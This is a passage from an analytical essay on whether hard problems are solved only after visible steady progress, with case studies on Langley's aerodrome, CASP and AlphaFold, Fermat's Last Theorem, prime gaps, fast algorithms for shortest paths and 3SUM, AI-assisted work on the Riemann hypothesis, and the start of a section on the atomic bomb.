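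Langley and the War Department's board blamed the launching gear. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which reproduces an account by the National Air and Space Museum, mostly disagrees. It calls scaling up the models a "grave error" because their aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a full-size machine.

Much of the structural problem comes from geometry. If a builder makes every dimension of a model four times larger, its weight grows 64-fold, but its wing area and the cross-section of its beams grow only 16-fold. Each square foot of wing then carries four times the load, and the beams are under four times the stress. A builder can avoid this by making the large machine lighter for its size, but then it becomes flimsy. Major Montgomery Macomb, who watched both launches for the War Department, reported that the machine had an "exceedingly small" margin of safety.

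Control was a separate problem. The models balanced themselves and flew best in calm air, so their flights could not show whether a person could control the full-size machine in gusts. Nobody had practised flying it, either. Good results with a small version can hide problems that appear only at full size, and people have the same worry about AI systems.

Macomb still thought the models had proved the design correct. In 1914 the aviator Glenn Curtiss got Langley's machine into the air, but only after significant modifications, according to Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines*. *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy* reports that Curtiss replaced the wings' flimsy hollow ribs with solid wood. The 1914 flight is therefore weak evidence that the 1903 version could have flown.

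Bradshaw and Lienert credit the Wrights' success mostly to testing parts separately. Langley's failure also complicates this explanation, because he too had measured the forces on model surfaces and run his engine on a test stand. Unlike Langley, the Wrights had also found a way to practise control with a person aboard.

### Progress that few people noticed

Many informed people did not see the solution coming, which is surprising if the Wrights' progress was so steady. Two days after Langley's first failure, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take "from one million to ten million years" (quoted in Commonplace Facts, 2022). The Wrights flew 69 days later. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, the respected astronomer Simon Newcomb published an article on 22 October 1903 explaining why people couldn't fly.

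But some of the evidence was already in print. The Western Society of Engineers had published Wilbur's 1901 lecture in its journal. He lectured there again in June 1903, about the successful glides of 1902. The Henry Ford dates the pamphlet of that lecture, *Experiments and Observations in Soaring Flight*, to that August. Chanute had also watched some of the gliding. This counts as visible progress, even if most informed people never looked. The wind-tunnel results were harder to see, and the brothers still had not published them in 1908.

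The Wrights' own expectations are better evidence than the newspapers', but they also varied. In 1901 Wilbur, who knew their results firsthand, expected to wait fifty years for flight. He took their disappointing lift measurements as a sign that it was far off, but those measurements soon led the brothers to build a wind tunnel. Bradshaw reports that in 1903, before leaving for Kitty Hawk, they were confident enough to write a press release announcing their success.

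Doubts about the Wright brothers continued after their first flights. When the French inventor Robert Esnault-Pelterie built what he believed was a perfect copy of one of their gliders, it failed, and Europeans concluded that the brothers were bluffing. Other inventors made rapid progress only after details of the Wrights' machine became widely available in 1906, and by 1909 several of them had practical aeroplanes too.

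The "necessary" version of the claim requires only that steady progress came before the solution, even if few people besides those making it knew about it. The Wrights' measurements and glides are good evidence of such progress, and nobody needed hindsight to reconstruct it. But the prediction that a problem will stay unsolved when outsiders can't see anyone getting close requires progress that outsiders can see. In October 1903, an outsider who relied on the field's record of distances, or on Langley's wreck, would have had good reason to think that flight was far off. To know better, they would have had to find Wilbur's lecture in an engineering society's publications and realise that a well-controlled glider mattered more than a powerful engine.

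## Predicting the shapes of proteins

Biologists who predict the shapes of proteins have had a common test since 1994, unlike the inventors of flying machines, whose progress an outsider in 1903 had to guess. Every two years, independent judges score the biologists' methods on proteins whose shapes nobody has published. For more than a decade, scores on the hardest proteins barely rose. Then they climbed in 2018 and 2020, until the predictions were almost as accurate as laboratory measurements.

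A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and their order is the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read sequences from DNA, but measuring a shape can take years of work and equipment worth millions of dollars. In its announcement *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind, the AI company that later won the contest, counted 180 million known sequences and only about 170,000 measured shapes. The task is to calculate a protein's shape from its sequence.

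In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen argued that a protein's amino acid sequence should fully determine its shape, so it ought to be possible to calculate one from the other. But there are too many possible shapes to try them all. Cyrus Levinthal estimated in 1969 that a typical protein could fold in 10³⁰⁰ ways, compared with the 10²⁰ combinations of Simon's safe. Yet some proteins fold within milliseconds, so folding can't be a search through every shape one at a time.

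### A blind contest

In the early 1990s several new methods seemed to be making rapid progress. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) reports that the methods worked less well in practice than they had seemed to, and that some researchers may have "predicted" shapes they already knew. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland therefore started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction.

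Laboratories tell CASP's organisers about proteins whose shapes they have just measured but not made public, or will soon measure, so entrants can't look up the answers. The organisers release the sequences, and entrants usually have three weeks to send in predictions. Judges compare the predictions with the measured shapes without knowing which team made which prediction. Afterwards the organisers publish everything. In the 2020 round, 97 research groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*.

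The easiest CASP targets have close relatives whose shapes biologists already know, and entrants can use those shapes as templates. The hardest have no detectable relative of known shape. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that most CASP targets are harder to predict than a newly measured protein picked at random.

The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. Software lays the predicted shape over the measured one and checks one carbon atom in each amino acid. It finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre) and averages the four percentages:

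GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

If the percentages are 30, 50, 70 and 90, the prediction scores 60. A largely random prediction scores about 20. At about 50, the overall shape is right, and above 80, most details are too. Moult informally treats 90 as competitive with a laboratory measurement. Unlike the reward for EQU in Avida, the score gives credit for partly correct predictions.

### The scores from 1994 to 2020

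In the first round, predictions for the hardest targets were essentially random. After the second, one judge joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". The next three rounds brought real improvements, mostly because better search tools could find more distant relatives to use as templates. These tools did little for proteins without such relatives. According to Lupas and colleagues, overall progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016, and some people in the field wondered whether they would ever solve the problem.

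The organisers were more positive at the time. In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2011) wrote that methods were still advancing, though more slowly than in the early rounds. Part of the gain came from larger databases. *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker* reports that results corrected for this had largely levelled off by 2014.

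The scores may also have understated progress. Every round uses new proteins, and *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* explains that the targets tend to get harder as methods improve. Judges often score two parts of a protein separately if nobody can predict how they fit together. Once somebody can, the judges may score them as one larger, harder target. But this effect is unlikely to have masked gains as large as those that followed.

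| Round | GDT of the best predictions for hard targets | What a score at that level means |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | near random | no useful prediction |
| 2016 | about 40 | overall shape usually still wrong |
| 2018 | just over 60 | overall shape usually right |
| 2020 | about 85 | most details right |

DeepMind first entered the CASP prediction contest in 2018, with a system called AlphaFold. It came first, but it made the best prediction for only about a third of the targets, and other leading groups were using similar neural networks. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 across all targets, with an average error of about the width of an atom. Its median score on the hardest targets was 87.0, while the best predictions from other groups usually scored below 60 on them.

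The results were so good that one of the judges, Nick Grishin, said the team had either come close to solving the problem or somehow cheated. Lupas's group proposed a test using a membrane protein whose shape nobody knew, so the team could not have copied the answer. For almost a decade, the group had been unable to work out the protein's shape from its X-ray data. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point, the group solved the structure easily.

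This test also shows that the jump was more than an artifact of GDT. *Assessing the utility of CASP14 models for molecular replacement* examined how well predictions in general help researchers interpret X-ray data, and found a "step change" in that too. In earlier rounds the judges had not tried this with the hardest targets, because almost none of the predictions were accurate enough to be worth testing.

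### What the score did not measure

AlphaFold 2 depended on data that had been accumulating during the plateau. DeepMind trained it on the roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein shapes that laboratories had measured over about 50 years. The system also depended on the rapidly growing stock of protein sequences, which were useful even for proteins whose shapes nobody had measured.

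Sequences carry information about shape because of the way proteins evolve. When two amino acids touch, a change in one often makes a matching change in the other advantageous. Researchers can line up the sequences of related proteins from many species and look for positions that tend to change together. Those positions are probably in contact, and a list of contacts reveals a lot about the protein's shape.

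Researchers had wanted to use these correlated mutations since CASP began, but the results were poor for years. Early methods compared two positions at a time, and positions can change together without touching. If A touches B and B touches C, A and C may be correlated even if they don't touch. From about 2010, new methods analysed all the pairs at once and were much better at identifying real contacts. By 2014 David Baker's laboratory had used the approach to predict one CASP structure accurately without a template. In 2017 researchers showed that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, could find contacts even when a protein had few known relatives.

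CASP measured this progress separately. For each protein, judges took the contacts that a method was most confident about and checked what share were real. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that the best method's precision rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018 for contacts between amino acids at least 24 places apart on the chain. These contacts are the most useful for working out a protein's overall shape, so anyone who followed this measure had good reason to expect better predictions.

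But better information did not always raise the main score much. In 2014 CASP gave some entrants extra laboratory data on which parts of a protein lay close together. According to *Blind testing cross-linking/mass spectrometry*, the average score of the 19 groups that tried predicting both with and without these data rose only from 36.4 to 38.1. One explanation the researchers considered was that the targets were too hard for the methods of the time, even with accurate distance information. If so, the field could gain much useful knowledge before that knowledge raised GDT scores much.

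Deep learning also brought techniques from outside biology. AlphaFold 2 used "attention", which researchers had developed for processing language, to identify the most relevant related sequences. The first AlphaFold predicted the distances between amino acids, then used a separate procedure to turn them into a shape. In AlphaFold 2, training adjusted the whole calculation to make the final shape more accurate. Training took only a few weeks, on hardware that DeepMind called relatively modest for a leading AI system.

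Some of the field's work went into refining rough predictions, a step that turned out to be unnecessary. CASP added a category for refinement in 2008 because its organisers believed that only physics-based methods could reach atomic accuracy. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 reached it directly, and no refined prediction was nearly as accurate. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the organisers' assumption had been wrong.

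### Whether this was steady progress

CASP is about as good a way to drive progress as a scientific field could hope for. Entrants got a reliable score every two years, saw whose methods had worked, and could build on them. DeepMind published its 2018 methods, and by 2020 automatic servers run by other groups had matched the best results of 2018. After the 2018 round, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi had also publicly proposed training the whole calculation together.

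The case of RNA, another chain molecule that folds, suggests that the accumulated data were essential. In 2024, deep learning still predicted RNA shapes no better than older methods. RNA may be harder to predict, but Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think the more likely reason is that biologists have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. General-purpose AI systems also depend on such data. Zheng (2026), in *Dream-Folding-Bench*, found that AI coding agents predict protein shapes reasonably well when they can search databases of sequences and structures, but much less accurately when they can't.

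All this supports the "necessary" version of the steady-progress claim, but the version that requires visible progress fits the evidence much less well. Judged only by its scores on hard targets, the field in 2016 appeared to have been stuck for over a decade. The chemist Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said the 2020 result came decades before many people in the field would have predicted.

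The rise to 85 in 2020 was clearly a jump compared with the trend up to 2016. It was not a jump compared with the previous round alone, when the score rose by just over 20 points, since another gain of that size would have taken it above 80. But a single gain is a weak basis for a forecast, and Lupas and colleagues, who helped to judge the contest, write that nobody was prepared for the result.

Other measures would have helped only some of the time. Contact precision nearly tripled between 2014 and 2018, as the main score began to rise, but the best method's precision then hardly changed and was 75.1% in 2020. Database size was an even poorer guide, because the databases grew throughout the plateau and would have grown just as fast if nobody had found a way to use the data.

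A measure of progress can therefore stay flat while a field is progressing. GDT scores correctly showed that predictions for hard targets were improving very little, but they did not measure the accumulating methods and data that much better predictions would need. A plateau is not a hopeful sign in itself, because a field that is getting nowhere can have one too. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at what the eventual solution might need, and even the organisers were partly wrong about that in this field.

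### What remains unsolved

For single proteins, the 2020 result has held up. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that entrants in the 2024 round got the overall shape of every target right. They still made mistakes in the details, especially for shortened versions of natural proteins and for parts that change shape when they attach to another molecule. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute now offer more than 260 million predicted structures in their *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*.

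Scores for single proteins have been nearly flat again since 2020, this time probably because most predictions already match the measured shapes as closely as measurement errors allow.

Most proteins work together with other molecules, and predictions of how they combine have had mixed results. Predictions of how several proteins fit together improved greatly in 2022, but in 2024 they were probably still less accurate than laboratory measurements. Antibodies attached to their targets are particularly difficult to predict. About half of the predictions from AlphaFold 3, the latest version, of how drug-like molecules sit on a protein were accurate enough for a chemist choosing which compound to make next. Entrants predicted poorly how strongly the molecules bind, and they did no better when given the measured structures.

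Many proteins also switch between several shapes. The judges counted five of ten such targets in 2024 as partial successes, and entrants predicted previously unknown shapes with high accuracy for only one. Partly for this reason, Lupas and colleagues regard AlphaFold 2 as a first step towards a larger goal, which includes understanding how proteins fold, move and bind. Whether the problem is solved depends on how people define it, as with powered flight.

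CASP (2026) describes the 2024 results as a possible "performance plateau" and chose the categories for its 2026 round to encourage breakthroughs where deep learning has so far failed. Kryshtafovych and colleagues expect further gains from more data, better algorithms and combinations of deep learning with physics. 毛 and 杨 (2026) reported the first news from the 2026 round in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including for antibody complexes, by running several prediction programs and selecting the best result. These rankings compare the teams with one another, so they do not show whether accuracy has started to rise again.

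## Mathematical problems that were solved after long waits

Mathematics is a good place to look for any hard problems that are solved without steady progress, because a proof with one false step does not establish its theorem, whereas a predicted protein structure can be mostly right. Mathematicians can still measure progress indirectly, by settling special cases or proving weaker statements. They had such measures for all the problems below, but most of these measures were poor predictors of when the solution would come.

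### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy

*x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ

when *n* is greater than 2. Squares have plenty of solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5², but cubes and higher powers have none. For three and a half centuries mathematicians settled special cases. Fermat dealt with fourth powers, Leonhard Euler with cubes, and in the 19th century Ernst Kummer with large families of exponents at once. By 1993 computers had confirmed the theorem for every exponent up to four million.

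The number of exponents for which Fermat's Last Theorem had been proved was a misleading measure of progress. Infinitely many exponents always remained, and the eventual proof of the full theorem did not come from extending the list.

In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey pointed out that if *a*ᵖ + *b*ᵖ = *c*ᵖ had a solution, the equation *y*² = *x*(*x* − *a*ᵖ)(*x* + *b*ᵖ) would describe a strange elliptic curve. Elliptic curves are the solution sets of certain cubic equations, and number theorists studied them for their own sake. Beginning in the 1950s, Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura had developed the conjecture that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients corresponds to a modular form, an unusually symmetric function. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Frey's curve could not correspond to a modular form. A proof of the conjecture for curves of Frey's type would therefore also prove Fermat's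 Last Theorem.

From then on, experts knew which missing result would finish the proof, but most thought it was out of reach. John Coates, who had supervised Andrew Wiles's doctorate, later said he had doubted anyone could prove the conjecture. Wiles started work on it in 1986 and told almost nobody for seven years. He announced a proof in June 1993, but a colleague checking it found a gap. Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor closed the gap in September 1994 by reviving an approach Wiles had given up years before.

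Wiles's work fits the steady-progress claim fairly well, because he could check each step and build on it. Other number theorists knew what had to be proved and many of the tools, but they could not see his work, so in 1992 they had little more reason to expect a proof than in 1987.

### Gaps between primes

Prime numbers thin out as they get larger. Near a million the average gap between one prime and the next is about 14, and near 10¹⁰⁰ it is about 230. Pairs that differ by only two, such as 11 and 13, still turn up among large primes, and mathematicians have long believed that there are infinitely many of them. Until 2013 they could not prove even that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed number, however large.

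Mathematicians measured progress by comparing the smallest gaps between primes with the average gap. By 1966 they had proved that infinitely many gaps are less than half the average, and by 1988 less than a quarter. In 2005 Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım proved the same for any fraction above zero, however small. The average gap grows as the primes get larger, and so does any fixed fraction of it, so their result did not give a fixed bound. But they also showed how to get one. Primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, and a theorem from 1965 guarantees a similar evenness much more generally. If someone could prove slightly more evenness than that theorem does, it would follow that infinitely many gaps are smaller than some fixed number.

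In 2013 Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who worked alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes lie less than 70 million apart. Specialists already knew that a bound of this kind would follow from a stronger estimate of how evenly primes are distributed among arithmetic progressions, but they had tried for years to prove one without success. Zhang proved a restricted version of the estimate that was just strong enough to give the bound.

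After Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than a fixed bound, Terence Tao set up a Polymath project to lower it. By the end of July its participants had reached 4,680. In November James Maynard, who had recently finished his doctorate, reached 600 by a different method, and the project used his ideas to reach 246 in 2014. Participants could quickly tell whether an idea lowered the bound, and everyone started from the latest record. This was a clear example of steady progress, but it followed the breakthrough, because nobody could lower the bound until Zhang had proved that one existed. Even under strong unproven assumptions about the primes, the project's methods could not get below 6, so they could not by themselves have reached 2, the bound needed to prove the twin prime conjecture.

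Maynard's method used the theorem from 1965 and did not require Zhang's result. The experts of 2005 had been right that a fixed bound was close, but they did not need the result they thought was missing.

### Shortest routes and sums of three numbers

In computer science, the all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of *n* towns, given the lengths of the direct roads. The results would fill in a table of distances like those in some road atlases. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero.

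Textbook methods take about *n*³ steps for the first task and *n*² for the second, so doubling *n* makes the first take eight times as long and the second four times as long. Over several decades computer scientists found many faster methods, but the savings all grew more slowly than any fixed power of *n*, so the exponents stayed at 3 and 2. Theorists eventually adopted the hypothesis that no method could lower either exponent by any fixed amount, and used it to argue that many other problems were hard.

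In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, discovered the algorithm, and the two computer scientists then simplified, strengthened and extended it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

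In practical terms the gain is almost nothing. For shortest paths it is a factor of *n*^0.0005, which for a million towns comes to

1,000,000^0.0005 ≈ 1.007

or less than one per cent. To halve the number of steps, *n* would have to be 2²⁰⁰⁰, a number with 603 digits. Even these figures flatter the new method, because they leave out fixed costs that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call enormous. By contrast, dividing by the square of log₂ *n*, a typical saving of the older kind, gives a factor of about 400 at a million if fixed costs are again left out. Yet the older savings left the theorists' question open and the new one settled it, because the question was whether the exponent could fall at all. Measured in running time the advance was tiny. Measured by the exponent, which had not moved for decades, it was a jump.

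The algorithm grew out of a way to fill in part of a large table. Suppose there are *N* shops, *N* customers and *D* products, with *D* much smaller than *N*. The task is to count how many products on a customer's list a shop stocks, but only for *N*²/√*D* of the *N*² shop-customer pairs. Checking these pairs one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps, and filling in the whole table by fast matrix multiplication takes slightly more than *N*². Claude's algorithm takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063.

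The new algorithm starts from a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses a 1981 identity of Arnold Schönhage's to repeatedly break a big multiplication into smaller ones. The algorithm skips every branch of this process that contributes only to unwanted entries. Relatively few branches are necessary because, with Schönhage's identity, many wanted entries share the same ones. Skipping branches would not save enough work with most known identities.

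Earlier work had brought experts closer to the solution than they knew. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Theorists had also proved that anyone who could quickly find triangles in certain sparse networks could solve both shortest paths and 3SUM faster. They took this as evidence that finding the triangles was hard, and many came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. Once Claude had a fast way to find triangles in a suitable type of network, the same proofs turned it into faster algorithms for dozens of problems.

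There were a few hints to the contrary. 3SUM needs little more than *n* comparisons between sums of a few numbers, if one ignores the work of choosing which comparisons to make. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for some other famous hard problems, and the new algorithm does not affect them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that they and Claude found slightly better exponents but left them out because the algorithms were much more complicated. Gradual improvement may now follow, as it did with prime gaps.

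### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers. Each input can be plotted as a point on a plane, and its horizontal position is called its "real part". Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how accurate the standard estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the estimate is wrong by at most roughly *x*^*θ*. If the hypothesis is true, *θ* can be 1/2, its lowest possible value.

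One measure of progress on the Riemann hypothesis was the share of the zeta function's zeros that mathematicians could prove lay on the critical line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had raised this share from 41.6% to 67.2% by combining several earlier results. The rise was the largest for a long time, but the share was a misleading measure of progress. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* explained that even a share of 100% would leave room for a few zeros off the line. It quoted Maynard, who saw "no pathway" from such approaches to the hypothesis. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof either. In the paper on the result, Claude (2026) put the limit for a broad class of similar arguments at about 68.2%.

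A second measure was the bound on *θ*. For 167 years nobody could prove any bound below 1. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof by one of its models that *θ* is at most 7/8, known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. According to a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich had thought that someone might slightly widen the region known to be free of zeros, and would have counted that as a massive breakthrough. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) soon lowered the bound further, so here too refinement followed a breakthrough.

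Informed people did not conclude that the full hypothesis would be proved next. Alexander Dunn, whose earlier work with Maksym Radziwiłł contributed techniques to the proof, said on 22 October that it was "too early to say" whether the proof would help. kwnorton (2026) quotes him in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* and adds that a bound of 7/8 does not mean that 87.5% of the problem is solved.

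On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and an extension of it to a wider family of functions. They released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and the next day two organisations that support Lean certified it, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

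#### What the proof used

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, another post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge's announcement at length. In it Alpöge calls the proof a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. In 1969 Stepanov had found a new way to prove cases of an analogue of the hypothesis, which concerns curves over finite number systems and which André Weil had proved in the 1940s. Stepanov's idea was to build a function that equals zero at every point on the curve, and does so "many times over", as (*x* − 1)³ does at *x* = 1. If the curve has *N* points, the function vanishes *m* times at each, and its degree is *d*, then

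*N* × *m* ≤ *d*

so the curve has at most *d*/*m* points. A large *m* makes this a strong bound.

Mathematicians had no obvious equivalent of *m* for whole numbers, because finding one would require something like differentiating whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude obtained one from theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. To study the primes up to *X*, Claude proposed chaining √*X* of these lifts together. Alpöge told fellow mathematicians that this detail would astonish them.

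Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, had cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports this and describes a 15-step explanation by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. One of the central steps is to construct objects that are both highly divisible and limited in size. These properties are in tension because a positive whole number cannot be divisible by anything larger than itself.

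The November proof therefore used some old ingredients, but the quasi-Riemann proof does not seem to have been their main source. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, found many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, but at first glance he thought the November proof used "completely different ingredients", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). Alpöge's timeline begins with a different OpenAI announcement on 6 October, about a determinant in Stepanov's style, and ends on 16 November, so the steps that led most directly to the proof took about six weeks.

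#### Whether anyone thought it was close

Hardly anyone expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon. Mowshowitz reports that a week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, although some of their forecasts were probably out of date. Tao suggested "maybe 2050" only 35 days before the proof, when the quasi-Riemann result was already public. Claude itself gave the hypothesis a 0.05% chance of being solved within a 40-day window. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* adds that a panel of forecasters with strong records had put the chance of any further Millennium Prize problem being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

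A survey from that February, *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had outlined a possible strategy. Using only the primes below 13, it approximated the first 50 zeros, the most accurate to within 2.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. The November proof took a different route.

Alessandro Masullo had also been working on a proof, less visibly and without AI, for nearly 12 years. He released an incomplete draft of more than 900 pages on the same day as Alpöge. His former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, considered the draft credible, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), but Mowshowitz notes that by Masullo's own account it is far from ready. If it can be completed, a second proof will have been in progress for over a decade, much as Wiles's was, while forecasters expected to wait many more years.

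### Whether the accumulated tools pointed at the problem

Defenders of the steady-progress claim can reply that all of these proofs built on earlier mathematics. Wiles needed decades of research on elliptic curves, Zhang needed the 2005 paper, and Claude needed the work of Schönhage and Stepanov. Even the quasi-Riemann proof used many published tools. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's October results, lists cubic theta functions, several "large sieves" and a recursion by Roger Heath-Brown among them, and classes the proof as a combination that leans towards the new.

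All this is also true of problems that remain unsolved. Mathematicians publish new tools every year, and any of them might matter for any open problem. If this accumulation counts as progress on a problem, there is always progress on every open problem. To avoid the hindsight objection, defenders have to show that people could tell, before the problem was solved, that the accumulated work was relevant to that problem in particular.

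| Problem | Tools that mattered | What experts made of them beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Elliptic curves and modular forms | From 1986 they knew which conjecture would be enough, but few thought anyone could prove it |
| Gaps between primes | Sieves, and theorems on how evenly primes fall | From 2005 they thought a fixed bound was close |
| Shortest paths and 3SUM | Matrix multiplication from 1981–82, and proofs linking the problems | They took the links as evidence that faster methods did not exist |
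| Riemann hypothesis | Stepanov's argument and theta lifts | They knew the argument worked for an analogue, but not how to transfer it |

Prime gaps pass this test best, and Fermat's Last Theorem passes it only for the eight years before its proof. The other two results do not pass it. For shortest paths and 3SUM, the accumulated work correctly identified the obstacle, but experts drew the wrong conclusion from it. For the Riemann hypothesis, the analogue was a famous model that had inspired mathematicians for decades, but they had no sign that they were getting closer to copying it.

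In March, Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between existing areas. Rubinstein's account, in which the proof links the primes to elliptic curves and theta functions, fits the second description. Maynard told Hindustan Times that he could not yet tell how much of the proof was deep new theory and how much used existing techniques. If it mostly used existing techniques, mathematicians had the tools to prove the hypothesis for years without knowing it.

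Neither result outright refutes the claim that steady progress is necessary. Alpöge and Claude advanced step by step over six weeks, and a defender can count that as steady progress. But someone who predicts that a problem will stay unsolved because nobody is closing in on it is making a claim about the coming years. If all the progress can happen in six weeks inside one company, seeing none today is weak evidence that the problem will still be unsolved next year.

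### AI search as a mechanism of progress

In Anthropic's account of the August search, AI models had at least a rough way to make progress. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself. The copies checked one another's arguments and ran thousands of numerical tests against known zeros, so they could reject false ideas quickly.

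The search also produced a record of what had not worked. In a technical account that Anthropic published, Claude lists abandoned directions with short verdicts such as "no-go" and "underdetermined". It dismissed one of them, a "theta tower", with the words "no escape". Three months later, the successful proof relied on a long chain of theta lifts. The two ideas used theta functions for different purposes, so the verdict may have been correct. But anyone who read the list in August would have had little reason to suspect that theta functions would lead to a proof.

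The search had no measure of how near it was to a proof. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, and later attempts can then rely on it completely, but a valid step may lead nowhere. The models, or the people working with them, have to judge which steps are promising. For the Riemann hypothesis, both did. Alpöge chose the comparison with Stepanov's setting, and Claude then went beyond what he knew. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he acknowledged having only a limited command of some of the mathematics in the proof.

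Trying many problems at once partly makes up for having no measure of how close each one is to being solved. For its October release, OpenAI had a model try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. It produced 372 families of results, roughly one for every 11 problems, with an average of three hours' computing per solution. Nobody had to know in advance which problems were close to being solved, because some were and trying them all took few resources.

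Some progress toward solving a problem is visible only in the solver's general ability. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved a fairly well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points. In September another solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow. The quasi-Riemann result and the new exponents for shortest paths and 3SUM followed in October, and the Riemann hypothesis in November. The models' mathematical ability had improved quickly and publicly, while the measures specific to the Riemann hypothesis either stayed the same or did not point toward a solution. Protein prediction had also benefited from progress in another field when AlphaFold 2 borrowed a technique from language processing. Such outside progress is evidence that more problems will be solved, but weak evidence about which ones or in what order.

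Mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well because a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof. Mistakes still got through when nobody used such a check. Roberts reports in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* that some of the papers in OpenAI's release later needed correction or withdrawal. According to Mowshowitz, the three withdrawn manuscripts came from the group without Lean proofs.

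## The atomic bomb

The builders of the first atomic bombs had far less room for error than a mathematician, who can correct a mistake in a proof and try again. By the summer of 1945, they had enough enriched uranium for only one weapon. An American bomber dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August, killing tens of thousands of people. Nobody had exploded a bomb of that design before, and scientists had discovered the reaction that powered it less than seven years earlier.

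The physicist Leó Szilárd had the central idea, a nuclear chain reaction, in 1933. If a neutron could break up an atom's nucleus and release two more neutrons, those could break up two more nuclei, and so on. After about 80 doublings, the reaction would have split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. But Szilárd knew of no element in which it would work. In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons split uranium while they were looking for new elements. Szilárd realised that uranium might sustain his chain reaction. In July 1939, he and Eugene Wigner urged Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb, as Princeton Alumni Weekly recounts.

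Szilárd had acted early and with little feedback, which is rare. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for other people who had tried to prevent a severe problem years in advance, without much feedback or scientific support. It gave about 20 cases a score out of 10, and none matched Szilárd's 7.24. The scores are subjective, and most rest on half an hour's research.

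### The size of the jump

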